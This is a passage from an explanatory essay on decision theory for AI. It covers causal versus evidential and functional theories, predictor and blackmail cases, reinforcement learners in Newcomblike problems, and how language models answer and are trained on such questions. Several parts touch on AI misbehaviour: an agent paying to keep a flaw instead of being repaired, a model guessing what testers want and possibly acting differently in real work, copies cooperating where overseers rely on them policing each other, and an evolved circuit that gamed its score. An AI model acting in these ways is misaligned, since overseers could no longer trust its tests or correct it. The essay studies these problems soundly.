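The order of the two offers matters because it lets the Monday offer work even on a buyer who foresees everything. A simpler scheme would sell him the box and then charge a fee to take it back, but a buyer who saw this coming might not buy the box. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a general method that makes one bet part of the decision and offers another immediately afterwards. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer might pay an extra 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if his box is full, because he thinks this at least 50% likely. A moment later he thinks it only 25% likely, so he sells the ticket back for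 30 cents and loses 15 cents whatever the box holds. He would refuse the ticket if he foresaw the second trade.

Similar arguments come in other forms. In *Frustration and Delay*, a CDT agent turns down a free $1,000 because accepting it would mean choosing between two boxes in five minutes instead of now. She foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer and gains nothing in return. *Causal Decision Theory is false* has Suzie choose between two bets on a proposition P:

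| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 pays more whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends it if Suzie can't affect P. But P concerns the causes of her choice and is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. So she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers have amended CDT in response to examples set in deterministic universes, while Joyce and others defend the theory against such examples.

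One causalist reply to the Monday offer is that rationality applies to each choice separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that an agent controls a sequence of choices only by making each one when its time comes, so the sequence is rational if each choice in it is. On this view, a sure loss over two days doesn't show that either choice was irrational.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a rational agent may disagree with its earlier self. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans a CDT agent, the agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box. After the scan it would take both, because it can no longer affect the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer views the choice differently only because he is now making it. Appealing to disagreement with an earlier self also doesn't help with the original offer, which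 involves only one choice.

### Coins, ratification and indecision

A buyer could choose his box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. The box he picks would then be full at least half the time, and he would make at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin. It permits the toss only when the two boxes seem equally good, so an agent that breaks ties alphabetically also obeys CDT and keeps losing money. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then lose money, so a CDT agent picks a box without it.

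Some causalists add a requirement of *ratification*. An option is ratifiable if it is still the best one, judged causally, once the agent takes into account that he will choose it. None of the buyer's options passes this test:

| What the buyer learns he will do | Value of first box | Value of second box | Value of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy the first** | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |
| **Buy the second** | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
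| **Buy neither** | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |

Philosophers have known about this kind of instability since 1978, when Gibbard and Harper discussed a man trying to avoid Death. Death is good at predicting whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo, so whichever city he chooses, he has reason to wish he had chosen the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that tossing a coin is ratifiable if Death can't predict how it will land. The same is true of the boxes if the seller can't predict the coin. But if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, he would rather buy neither, so tossing a coin isn't ratifiable.

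Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer judge the options by what the buyer believes before he deliberates, but Schwarz thinks an option must be best by the buyer's beliefs at the moment of choice for CDT to recommend it. As the buyer leans towards one box, he becomes more confident that it is empty and leans back towards the other, so on this view he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

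If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz says that buying neither box seems intuitively better, though he can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance in such a case. Someone who knows that he will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday might then do well to pay the $0.20.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it helps an engineer less. A deterministic program has to do something when its deliberation fails to settle, and anyone who has its code can work out what it will do. The engineer could add a rule that the program buys nothing in such cases, but CDT doesn't supply that rule, so she would have to justify it on other grounds.

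Schwarz is more troubled by an example of Gallow's. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She has put nothing in the box you will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose you have taken A:

- *If you won't swap*, A is empty and B holds $100. Swapping would have made you $40 better off.
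- *If you will swap*, A holds the debt and B is empty. Swapping makes you $40 better off here too.

Under CDT, you should therefore swap whether or not you expect to, and you lose $60. An EDT agent keeps the first box and loses nothing. Schwarz replies that the setup favours EDT agents, because a CDT agent's first box contains a debt and an EDT agent's doesn't. This resembles Lewis's claim that the riches in Newcomb's problem were reserved for the irrational. Schwarz's reply may excuse the person who swaps, but it is little help to someone who has to send an agent into a market where others can decide how to treat it.

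### Avoiding the loss without giving up causal reasoning

The money-extraction argument doesn't prove that a rational agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the seller's first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each of the seller's boxes then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, as a causalist would, because doing so is $1,000 better on every set. But he no longer maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

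Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, change the agent's beliefs about where it is. A predictor might work by simulating the agent, and then the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it gives each possibility 50%. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One box is therefore better by

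$$0.5\times\$1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times\$1{,}000=\$499{,}500 .$$

The agent still counts only what its act causes. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is compatible with following the best policy whenever other parts of the world depend smoothly on the agent's policy. In these cases, the agent can use a systematic method to assign probabilities to the places where it might be, and CDT then accepts the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

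They apply this to a harsher Adversarial Offer, in which the predictor in effect runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four act alike. The best policy is to decline about 95% of the time and otherwise buy, which earns about a cent on average. CDT can accept this policy, given suitable beliefs, but it may also accept worse policies. Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always work if the dependence can change abruptly.

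### What a CDT agent would change about itself

One might expect a capable agent to notice such losses and rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would have reason to, but they argue that it would not end up with a satisfactory way of making decisions. Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. It has four steps:

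1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to modify itself.
4. They play each other once.

At the first step, a CDT agent considers what modifying itself would cause. If it stays as it is, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the new code, both players will cooperate, and it will get 2. CDT therefore recommends the change. The change has to last, because an agent free to apply CDT again at the third step would turn itself back into a defector.

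Suppose the agent misses its first chance. At the third step, neither player's modification can affect the other, so an agent that makes itself cooperate expects 1 less than one that leaves itself alone. Both leave themselves alone, and each gets 1. CDT's advice changed, even though the agent's preferences did not, because after the copying the agent could no longer affect the other player's code.

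Soares and Fallenstein work out which decision rule a CDT agent would adopt if it could modify itself at time *t*. From then on, the agent would do whatever would have been best according to causal counterfactuals constructed at *t*. People often call this rule "son of CDT". Suppose one predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent adopts the rule on Tuesday, and a second predictor scans it on Wednesday. When both later offer it Newcomb's problem, it will take both boxes from the first and one box from the second, even if the predictors are equally accurate.

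Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar oddity in a version of CDT that follows whatever policy the agent would have liked to commit to before its first decision. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans the agent, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. It takes one box because on Thursday it would have wanted to commit to doing so, although it had no way to commit. If it had faced no decision until Saturday, it would have taken both boxes, and it is hard to see why the offer of a peppermint should make this difference.

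Even among dependences that begin after the change, the new rule covers only those that the change itself affects, such as one created by a later scan of the new code. Two unrelated agents might come to think alike next year because they read the same textbook. Neither can affect the other's choices by modifying itself now, so CDT gives neither a reason to become an agent that would cooperate with the other.

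Whether the agent would protect itself from the Adversarial Offer also depends on timing. If it can modify itself before Sunday's prediction, it will rule out buying any box the seller could predict it would buy, because the seller would leave that box empty. By Monday the boxes are already full or empty. An agent that can bind itself then will again find that at least one box seems worth $0.50 or more, and will commit to buying that one. It avoids the certain loss of $0.20 but still loses $0.25 on average.

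### Retro Blackmail

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher releases a virus only if she expects an AI system to pay her to stop it. A CDT agent would commit itself to refusing if it could do so before she obtained its code. In Retro Blackmail, she already has the agent's *original* source code, so it has no such opportunity. The agent can still modify itself before she decides whether to release the virus, but she accounts for this when predicting whether it will pay. As before, she demands $100 million, and the virus would cost each of them $150 million.

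The obvious repair is for the agent to make itself refuse. If the original code leads to an agent that repairs itself, the researcher can work this out and will leave it alone. But a CDT agent holds fixed whatever she will conclude from the old code. Let *p* be its probability that the copy she is studying would avoid the repair, in which case she releases the virus. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

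$$\text{with the repair: } 150p \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } 100p .$$

The repair looks worse by $50*p* million whenever *p* is above zero. An agent certain that its copy would avoid the repair would pay $49 million to keep from being repaired itself. If it then paid the ransom, it would lose $149 million in total. The $49 million figure depends on that certainty, as Soares and Fallenstein point out in a footnote. At *p* = 10%, the agent would pay no more than $5 million.

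An earlier chance to modify itself wouldn't help, because the agent can act only after its original code was written, and nothing it does can change what that code said. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar case in which a predictor relies on a person's genes. By the time she is old enough to commit herself to anything, the commitment can't affect the prediction, so under CDT she should still take both boxes. Only someone acting before her birth could have changed the prediction, and for a computer program that person is the programmer.

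### How much Retro Blackmail shows

Soares and Fallenstein say that *anyone* with the original code could put the agent in this position, but they don't estimate how often outsiders would have the code. The developer has it, and many others may too if the developer publishes it or someone steals it. The blackmailer must also be able to predict from the code how the agent will behave after everything it has since learned and every change it has made to itself. And she must be willing to release a virus that could cost her as much as it costs her victim.

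She needn't be certain that the agent will pay. If she is indifferent to risk and thinks it will pay with probability *r*, she expects to gain 100*r* − 150(1 − *r*) million dollars, which is positive when *r* is above 60%. The researcher in the example hates risk and would want better odds. If the system changes a great deal in use, knowing its first version may not make her even 60% confident. The Adversarial Offer seems the more practical danger, because that seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance and can learn to do so by watching the agent trade. A programmer can also guard against it more easily, by forbidding such purchases.

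Soares and Fallenstein say that repairing itself is "clearly" preferable for the agent. They compare a case in which both the agent and the researcher's copy choose the repair with a case in which neither does. A causalist will reject this comparison, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy. So if the example is meant to prove that the agent *chooses* badly, it assumes what is in dispute.

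It doesn't strictly need logical counterfactuals, though. An EDT agent would accept the repair, treating its own choice as good evidence of what its copy would choose. A CDT agent might accept it too if it thought it could be the copy, as Cooper and colleagues suggest for Newcomb's problem. Suppose it gives this possibility 50% and cares about the real agent's money either way. Let *h* be the probability that the *other* instance makes the repair. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are now

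$$\text{with the repair: } \tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times150(1-h)=75-75h$$

$$\text{without it: } \tfrac12\big[100(1-h)+150h\big]+\tfrac12\times100(1-h)=100-25h .$$

The first half of each sum covers the case in which the agent is the copy. In that case, repairing itself keeps the researcher from releasing the virus. If it doesn't repair itself, she releases the virus, and the real agent loses $100 million if it pays or $150 million if it has made itself refuse. Repairing itself is better by at least $25 million for every value of *h*.

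So the agent resists the repair only if it is fairly sure that it isn't the copy. This is a natural belief if the researcher only reads the code and reasons about it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify even with a prediction that involves no simulation, if the prediction is bound to match what the agent does, though many people will find that hard to accept.

The programmer can reach the same answer without any of this. Before deploying an agent, she can compare installing one that would pay with installing one that would refuse. Installing one that would refuse causes the researcher to hold back, so ordinary causal reasoning favours it. Retro Blackmail therefore gives a causalist a good reason not to build an agent that always follows CDT, even if she thinks such an agent would choose correctly when the time came.

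### Accepting CDT without building a CDT agent

Soares and Fallenstein make the same observation about Counterfactual Blackmail, where CDT recommends paying once the virus is out but also recommends constructing agents that refuse. These recommendations don't contradict each other if CDT is a criterion, because building a machine is also an act. If a machine that follows some other procedure would cause better outcomes, CDT recommends building it. Some people who find CDT the most plausible account of rational choice say they wouldn't want an AI system to follow it consistently.

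The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a person can be right to take both boxes and also right to train himself to take only one. It separates *conditional* rationality, which judges an act taking the agent's circumstances as given, from *nonconditional* rationality, which also counts any mistakes that led to them. Someone who takes both boxes may have prepared badly for Newcomb's problem but still choose rationally once he faces it.

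Ethical theories can have this feature too. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good, and also that people who try to calculate how much good every act would do end up doing less good. Philosophers call such a theory *self-effacing*, and don't usually think this refutes it.

Supporters of UDT think it counts more heavily against CDT. The rule a CDT agent would adopt treats two equally accurate predictors differently because of when they made their scans. If causalists are willing to install a rule that sometimes tells an agent to leave a visible $1,000 on the table, it is unclear why they should prefer this complicated rule to UDT. Causalists can answer that UDT has a worse fault as a *criterion*, because under UDT an act is sometimes right even when the agent can see that it will only do harm, as in MacAskill's case of the bomb. People weigh these two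 faults differently, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

The two sides disagree much less about what to build. If the programmer installs the code before anyone reads or copies it, both will want an agent that takes one box, refuses blackmailers and cooperates with its own copies. They may still disagree if several programmers think alike, as in the earlier case of the two designers.

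This agreement counts against building a CDT agent and leaving it to find a better theory. When others base their predictions on the agent's original code, the programmer can change those predictions but the agent can't. If the programmer leaves the repair to the agent, CDT may advise it to pay to keep the fault.

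## How trained systems behave in problems with predictors and copies

A programmer can write a short program that refuses blackmailers, but nobody writes the rules by which a large neural network chooses. Engineers adjust the network's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common, then test the result. So for today's systems, the question is which choices training produces when someone can predict the system or run a copy of it.

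### What a learner can settle on

The clearest mathematical results concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a self-driving car. In a trial, the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving would probably earn more reward, because it prevents accidents and loses little time. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, people start to cut them off, which slows careful driving more than the trial suggested. The reward therefore depends both on what the car does on a given day and on its policy, which is the probability it assigns to each act in each situation.

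Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners. In a problem with a single repeated choice, such an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the reward from each act. After taking act *a* and receiving reward *r*, it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha\, r$$

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the agent learns. The agent usually takes the act with the highest estimate and tries the others less and less often over time.

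In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box, but not which act it will happen to draw. She guesses "one box" with probability *p*. Taking one box pays 10 if she guessed that and 0 otherwise, and taking both pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5 \qquad \text{the policy as a whole: } 5+5p .$$

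The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 a round. But however often the agent takes one box, it finds that taking both earns 5 more. If it takes one box 90% of the time, for example, it averages 9 when it takes one and 14 when it takes both. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the agent drifts towards always taking both, which earns 5 a round.

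The general result uses the idea of ratification, which some causalists apply to single options. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it ever takes is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy:

$$\pi(a)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ q_\pi(a)=\max_{a'}\,q_\pi(a')$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability of taking act *a*, and *q*_π(*a*) is the expected reward from *a* for an agent whose policy is π. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the act that looks best. If it settled on any other policy, its accurate estimates would rank another act higher, and it would change its policy. In the example, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

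The theorem also applies to copies. If an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that draws its moves from the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by changing its own policy while the other's stayed fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, only defection is ratifiable, so if a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be to defect.

These algorithms do not follow CDT in general. When the learner tries acts at random and the predictor can't foresee them, the learner measures the causal effects of its acts. If the predictor can usually foresee even the random choices, taking one box earns more on average, so the same learner learns to do that. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with maximum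 expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The boundedly rational inductive agents described earlier also learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues chose a predictor that can't foresee random choices because they thought it more realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its code can estimate the probability of each act.

The outcome also depends on how much the learner explores. If it stops taking both boxes early on, it may never discover that doing so earns more, and it can keep taking one box and earning 10. For learners like this, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the acts the agent keeps taking must earn the same, and any policy of always taking the same act meets that condition. Thorough exploration, which engineers usually want, leads the learner to the worse policy here.

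### Learners that never settle

If rewards and the chances of moving between situations vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may still fail to reach one. Suppose the man trying to avoid Death earns 10 if they are in different cities and 0 if they are in the same one, and Death knows how likely he is to choose each city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose Damascus or Aleppo with equal probability, which is also the best policy.

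A common design called ε-greedy gives nearly all the probability to whichever act currently looks best, so it never chooses Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. If the agent starts by favouring Damascus, Death is nearly always there, the estimate for Damascus falls below the one for Aleppo, and the agent switches. Death follows, and the agent switches back.

Another design, *softmax*, gives each act a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *Q*(*a*)/β, so acts that look about equally good get similar probabilities. The "temperature" β falls over time, so the agent becomes more likely to take the act that looks best. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, where the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran the learner 20,000 times at each of many cooling speeds, with 5,000 rounds per run.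 It reliably reached the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Softmax doesn't always work either. In a case Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy takes each of three acts a third of the time. Near that policy, taking any act slightly more often increases its reward, so the agent moves away from the policy. Further out, each act's reward depends on how often the agent takes the next act in a cycle, so the agent keeps shifting its preference from one act to another. They prove that a learner of this kind almost surely never settles on a policy.

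They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors, though they haven't proved it. The opponent samples its move from the agent's own policy, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would draw every round, for an average of 0. But an agent that mostly plays rock faces an opponent that mostly plays rock, so paper looks better, then scissors, then rock again. In their experiments, ε-greedy agents went round this cycle more and more slowly. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest average any policy can get.

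Bell and colleagues chose these examples to make the dependence on policy extreme. They expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens around a car depends on what the car does rather than on its reputation. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy. The theorems also don't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, without estimating the value of each act, and engineers use methods of this kind to train language models.

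The learner might fix this by estimating the value of whole policies. In the Newcomb example, it would compare 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for simple Newcomblike problems that ranks policies by a cautious lower estimate of their reward. Bell and colleagues think it is still unclear how practical it would be to learn the value of policies.

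### How the reward is computed

So far, the reward has come directly from the world. In practice, a person or a program often has to judge how well the agent did, and that judgement can also depend on a decision theory. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer. The overseer wants good results in the world and scores each act by her estimate of them.

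In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, she scores the agent by that amount, and her own decision theory doesn't matter. The agent takes both boxes if it reasons causally and one box if it follows EDT.

Now suppose that someone invests the money out of sight, so that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. She has to estimate the rest. If she uses ordinary conditional probabilities, she gives one box a score of

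$$0.9\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

and both boxes a score of

$$0.1\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000 .$$

Even a strict causal reasoner now takes one box, because doing so *causes* the higher score. If the overseer instead holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, as CDT requires, both boxes always score 1,000 more and even an EDT agent takes both. Oesterheld proves that this holds generally for the two extreme cases:

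| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the result | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | EDT | acts as CDT advises | acts as EDT advises |
| **EDT** | CDT | acts as EDT advises | acts as CDT advises |

Suppose an overseer accepts CDT and sees only the agent's act. If the agent takes both boxes, she concludes, as an overseer who rejects CDT would, that the opaque box was probably empty. But if she scores the agent by that estimate, she trains it to take one box. To train it to take both boxes, which she considers rational, she has to give scores that she knows are inaccurate estimates of what the agent achieved.

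Designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should therefore have her score acts before she sees their results, though Oesterheld warns that less accurate scores may slow learning. His proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and a settled way of using it, so it doesn't show what a learning process would produce. It does suggest one way language models could acquire a view on these problems. A grader scoring a written answer to Newcomb's problem has no payout to observe, so the score depends on what the grader thinks of the answer.

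### What language models answer

By August 2026, the best language models could answer nearly all questions about Newcomblike problems that have agreed answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of such questions right on DTBench, a multiple-choice test of decision theory. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

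DTBench has 537 questions, most of them by Oesterheld, and tests competence separately from attitude. The 407 competence questions, such as what a given theory recommends to an agent that faces its own copy, have correct answers. The 130 attitude questions cover the model's own view, such as whether it would recommend taking one box. A model can correctly answer that CDT recommends taking both boxes and still recommend taking one, so the attitude questions don't count towards the score.

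The strongest models don't choose CDT when asked directly which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), a research note on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. Another LessWrong post, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), tested the models current at the start of the year on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. They took one box and chose to smoke. Every model in a June 2025 test also took one box.

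FDT recommends this pair of choices, and so does EDT if Eells's tickle defence is right. The models' answers to the two problems don't fit CDT, but we can't tell from them which rival theory does fit.

Anthropic included a test of this kind in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its published report on the model's abilities and safety. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the card, describes a chart on which models that scored higher on decision-theoretic competence also agreed more often with EDT, in a nearly linear relationship. Oesterheld and others found a similar pattern when they first published their dataset in December 2024. Models that were more competent in decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models that scored higher on two general measures, the exam-style test MMLU and the user rankings of Chatbot Arena.

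The commentary suggests that the line really shows growing agreement with something like FDT, which the test can't measure directly. It points out that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked. Members of the team behind the dataset replied that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the questions, so the chart supports both readings equally. They then looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. Leaving out questions that they considered ambiguous tests of attitude, there were 17:

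- On 13, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so the model was departing from both.
- On two, FDT disagrees with ordinary EDT because FDT is updateless.
- One mentioned EDT by name, and one was unclear.

So FDT explains few of the departures. In one of the 13 cases, the model chose the equivalent of giving up smoking, although both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking in that problem.

The ambiguous questions show that attitudes are hard to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might also answer "no" because they think an assistant has no duty to warn her.

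### Training a model against its own copies

The correlation might mean that models reject CDT as they understand it better, but more capable models also differ from earlier ones in their training data and training methods. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that trained a single model, Kimi K2.6, by having it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

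For each of 32 descriptions of the game, the researchers generated 16 answers at a time and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If *k* of the 16 cooperate, the scores are

$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{(k-1)-(16-k)}{15}=\frac{2k-17}{15} \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } \frac{2k}{15} .$$

With 12 cooperators, cooperating scores about 0.47, defecting scores 1.6, and the average is 0.75. The training method makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns to defect. Defecting scores 17/15 more than cooperating for every mixture of answers, even though each member scores 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. Bell and colleagues found the same problem in value-based learners, but their theorems don't cover this training method.

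The training also changed what the model said about decision theory in the abstract. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Seventy steps of training on one kind of game were enough to cause these changes, so a model's competence doesn't determine its attitude.

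The research note's experimenters designed the setting to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a developer would train a commercial model on exact copies of this game. Ordinary multi-agent training might push towards CDT much more weakly, and developers could perhaps train the effect away.

One reader who prefers FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting too. That is plausible if the model cares about how training changes it. When all 16 answers are the same, none scores above average, so a group in which every answer cooperates gets no more reinforcement than one in which every answer defects. So although the experiment shows that training can make a model defect and endorse CDT, defecting here is not necessarily a sign of causal reasoning.

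### Whether stated answers predict conduct

In practice, a model's behavior toward a copy of itself matters more than which decision theory it names. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping AI systems honest have the systems police one another and rely on them defecting against one another. A designer who adopts such a proposal would want to know whether she can predict the systems' behavior from their answers to a questionnaire.

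The Kimi experiment gives her some reason to think so, since training that rewarded only choices in a game also changed the model's opinions. It doesn't show that one could have predicted the choices from the opinions. Before the training, the same model cooperated with its copy at different rates depending on how the researchers described the game, so no single stated preference for a theory could have predicted all of those rates. The researchers had picked their 32 descriptions to cover a range of rates.

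The model's stated opinions also depended on the wording of the question. After training, 18 of its 20 answers were that cooperating with a copy is irrational, compared with none before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, whose users typically favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, all 20 answers were no. The model's written reasoning on the second question tended to shift towards the view that cooperating is rational.

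Another problem is that the model may be guessing what the questioner wants. In a sample of its reasoning from the start of training, it switches several times between defecting and cooperating, and writes that many such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation when the opponent is a copy. A model that guesses in this way may act differently when it meets a copy during ordinary work.

Cooper and colleagues also measure whether models' stated beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent. In one check, a model gives the probability of a claim and, separately, the probability that this claim and another are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below perfect consistency on such checks. If a model's answers to related questions conflict, at least some of them predict its behavior poorly.

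None of these tests compares a model's questionnaire answers with its choices in a real task where it could gain or lose something, so for now the 100 out of 100 for FDT is evidence about what the models say when asked.

### Capability without a settled theory

Meanwhile, the same family of systems has become very capable. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. But time horizons are an incomplete measure of ability. Cooper and colleagues cite another METR report from 2026, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to check.

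Claude Mythos also did very well on the decision theory questions that have correct answers, but on the attitude questions it was far from always agreeing with EDT. A developer doesn't seem to need to settle such questions before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has more than forty pages on capabilities such as software engineering and multi-agent work, but no section on decision theory.

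Developers built systems that can do a long day's skilled work or more before anyone had settled which decision theory such systems should follow. Soares and Fallenstein could accept this, since they never claimed that capability had to wait for the theory. The systems' capability gives only limited support to the view that causal reasoning is good enough, because nobody has shown that they reason causally when they choose. The theorems on world models imply at most that a capable agent knows a lot about causes. When asked, the strongest models tend to reject causal decision theory. In games against a copy, Kimi's choices changed with the description of the game and with a short course of training.

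## Whether a capable system can be trusted without the ideal theory

Soares and Fallenstein warned that powerful AI might be built before there was a finished decision theory, so the success of systems built without one doesn't refute them. Because of this risk, they looked for research problems whose solutions would make a system safe, not just more intelligent. To refute them, someone would have to show that people can have good grounds for trusting a system built without that theory.

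Rohin Shah, one of the programme's critics, similarly argues that neglecting the theory today does little harm if nobody can build powerful AI without it, because researchers will have to finish it first. In his view, the danger is that people can build powerful AI without the theory and that doing so leads to a catastrophe.

### What tests leave open

Suppose a system passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet in use. If it failed in 0.3% of those situations, it would have had only about a 5% chance of passing every test, so its developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower. Being equally confident that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

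This reasoning works only if the tests resemble the situations in which people use the system. Soares and Fallenstein expect systems smarter than people to meet situations that their programmers neither experienced nor imagined. A system may also create such situations by carrying out plans that no person would have thought of. An adversary who has read its code can choose the situations in which it does worst, as the seller does in the Adversarial Offer, so a good average over random tests is weak evidence that the system will do well against one.

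This is why Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of the problem and an explanation of why the system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until somebody has designed the system, but people can work on the definition now, and decision theory is part of that definition.

### The circuit that became a radio

Their main example comes from Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the components that normally control the timing. He attached ten transistors to a test board with switches that a computer set to connect them in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm tried many wiring patterns, scored the output of each, and made new patterns from the best ones.

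When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, he got nowhere, because ten transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For signals above 60 cycles a second, the score was

$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\big)$$

Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* is its average frequency, *k* is a constant, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. A strong, steady signal at the target frequency scores best.

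Half of the twenty runs produced a working oscillator. When the researchers examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, they found that some had scored well without oscillating stably. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the test board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score, and the scoring formula did not depend on their source.

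Soares and Fallenstein say that the algorithm would have evolved an oscillating circuit on a simulated board. That isn't certain, because when the researchers simulated the circuits that had worked, the simulated versions didn't oscillate. But a simulation without radio waves couldn't have produced a radio.

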